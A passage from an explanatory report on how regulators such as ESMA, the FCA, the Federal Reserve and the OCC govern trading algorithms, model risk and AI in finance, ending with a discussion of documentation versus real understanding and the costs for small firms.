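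The FCA's review is more useful as evidence of what firms do than of what works, because it relied on supervisors' judgment to identify good practices and did not compare accident rates. It also reported its findings as applying to "some" or "most" firms, without counts.

Algorithms from outside suppliers were another weak point. Some firms had a poor technical understanding of how their suppliers had developed them, and firms that used them relied on the supplier's simulations. ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for any algorithm it buys or rents. Where the firm cannot check something itself, it may rely on a contract in which the supplier promises to comply. Such a contract settles who pays after an accident, but it does not help the firm's staff predict what the program will do.

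ESMA is more tentative about AI. RTS 6 does not mention AI, so ESMA recommends that firms cover it in their annual self-assessments, and it lists retraining a model among the changes that may require new tests. It also says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That is a reasonable aim, but it may be impossible for some learned systems, such as the simulated Q-learning traders. ESMA's more practical advice is to set order limits that account for the whole range of signals a model might produce, since such limits work whether or not anyone can explain the model.

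ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding, so the briefing's check on cumulative child orders is an expectation that supervisors may apply, not a new law.

### What banks have to do about models

The guidance for American banks is less binding. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many of the older ideas, including that developers should begin with a clear statement of what a model is for, and that banks should test it before use, monitor it afterwards and know its limitations.

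The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. Many organisations neglect the last condition; the staff who warned about Robodebt, for example, did not have that influence.

The new guidance does not cover simple arithmetic, or software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Yet an error in a simple sum can cause people to lose their homes. Wells Fargo's fee error could fall outside the guidance. Adding a legal fee to a balance is arithmetic, but the result fed a tool that also estimated whether a new loan would pay, which looks more like a model, so a bank could argue either way.

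The regulators also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break a law or operate unsafely.

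In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. It covers what an AI system may do, which actions need human approval, and how a bank would suspend the system or reverse its actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework is for the OCC's examiners and places no new requirements on banks. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that American regulators have also proposed looser guidance on outside suppliers, again without enforceable standards.

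| Rule or guidance | Binding | What staff should understand | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Yes | The firm's controls on orders | How the algorithms work |
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Yes | In general terms, how the algorithms work | Nothing specific on AI |
| ESMA's 2026 briefing | No | How AI affects an algorithm's decisions | A way to verify the explanation |
| US model-risk guidance | No | A model's purpose and limits | Fixed rules, generative and agentic AI |

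All four rules apply to finance, and none would have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Borrowers also have rights, such as the right to a notice explaining a credit refusal, but these apply only after the lender has decided.

### When documents replace understanding

Most of these rules require documents, because a supervisor can inspect documents much more easily than what staff understand. Firms may become good at producing the documents without understanding their systems. A firm can have a complete inventory, a detailed policy and a signed certificate, and still have nobody who could say what an algorithm would do if its data feed failed. Knight, for example, had reviewed its controls and certified them in good faith.

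AI could make this worse. ESMA wants firms to assess their compliance article by article and give reasons, and a language model can produce a plausible self-assessment in that format in minutes. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of how British financial firms use AI. It warned against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also found that some firms had installed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and had no clear way to deal with problems.

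Documents cannot replace a team's understanding, as Naur argued, but they are still worth keeping, because a new employee is better off with imperfect documents than with none. A firm does not have to wait for an accident to find out whether anyone uses them. It could give a compliance officer the inventory entry for an algorithm, describe ten market situations from the past year, and ask whether the algorithm bought, sold or did nothing in each. Someone who guessed would get three or four right. If an officer who has read the entry does no better, either the entry is uninformative or the officer has not understood it.

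Supervisors could do the same during an inspection. This would take them longer than reading a policy, and staff would prepare for it, but to prepare they would have to learn how the algorithm behaves.

### The cost to small firms

Many of these practices cost about the same whatever a firm's size. If an independent risk officer costs $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million and 0.04% for one that takes in $500 million. A firm with five employees may also have nobody who is independent of its traders. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, or an IT department able to challenge traders properly.

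Regulators ask less of smaller or simpler firms. The FCA found that small and medium-sized firms did less detailed self-assessments, and it mostly accepted this as proportionate. In the United States, the $30 billion threshold leaves most banks largely outside the model-risk guidance, and the OCC has told small community banks that they need not validate their models every year.

It makes sense to reduce paperwork this way, but not the limits themselves. How much harm a program can do depends on how many orders it can send or decisions it can make, and a small firm can run a very fast program. ESMA therefore applies order limits to every algorithmic order, whatever the size of the firm.

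Limits are also among the cheaper protections. The gateway check described above takes a few lines of code, although connecting it to reliable counts takes much longer. A small firm that trades through a larger broker gets some extra protection because European rules require the broker to apply its own limits to the firm's orders. Deleting old code and running fewer algorithms can reduce risk and save money. A small firm that can afford only some of these practices should probably set limits and simplify its systems first, and leave the longer documents for later.
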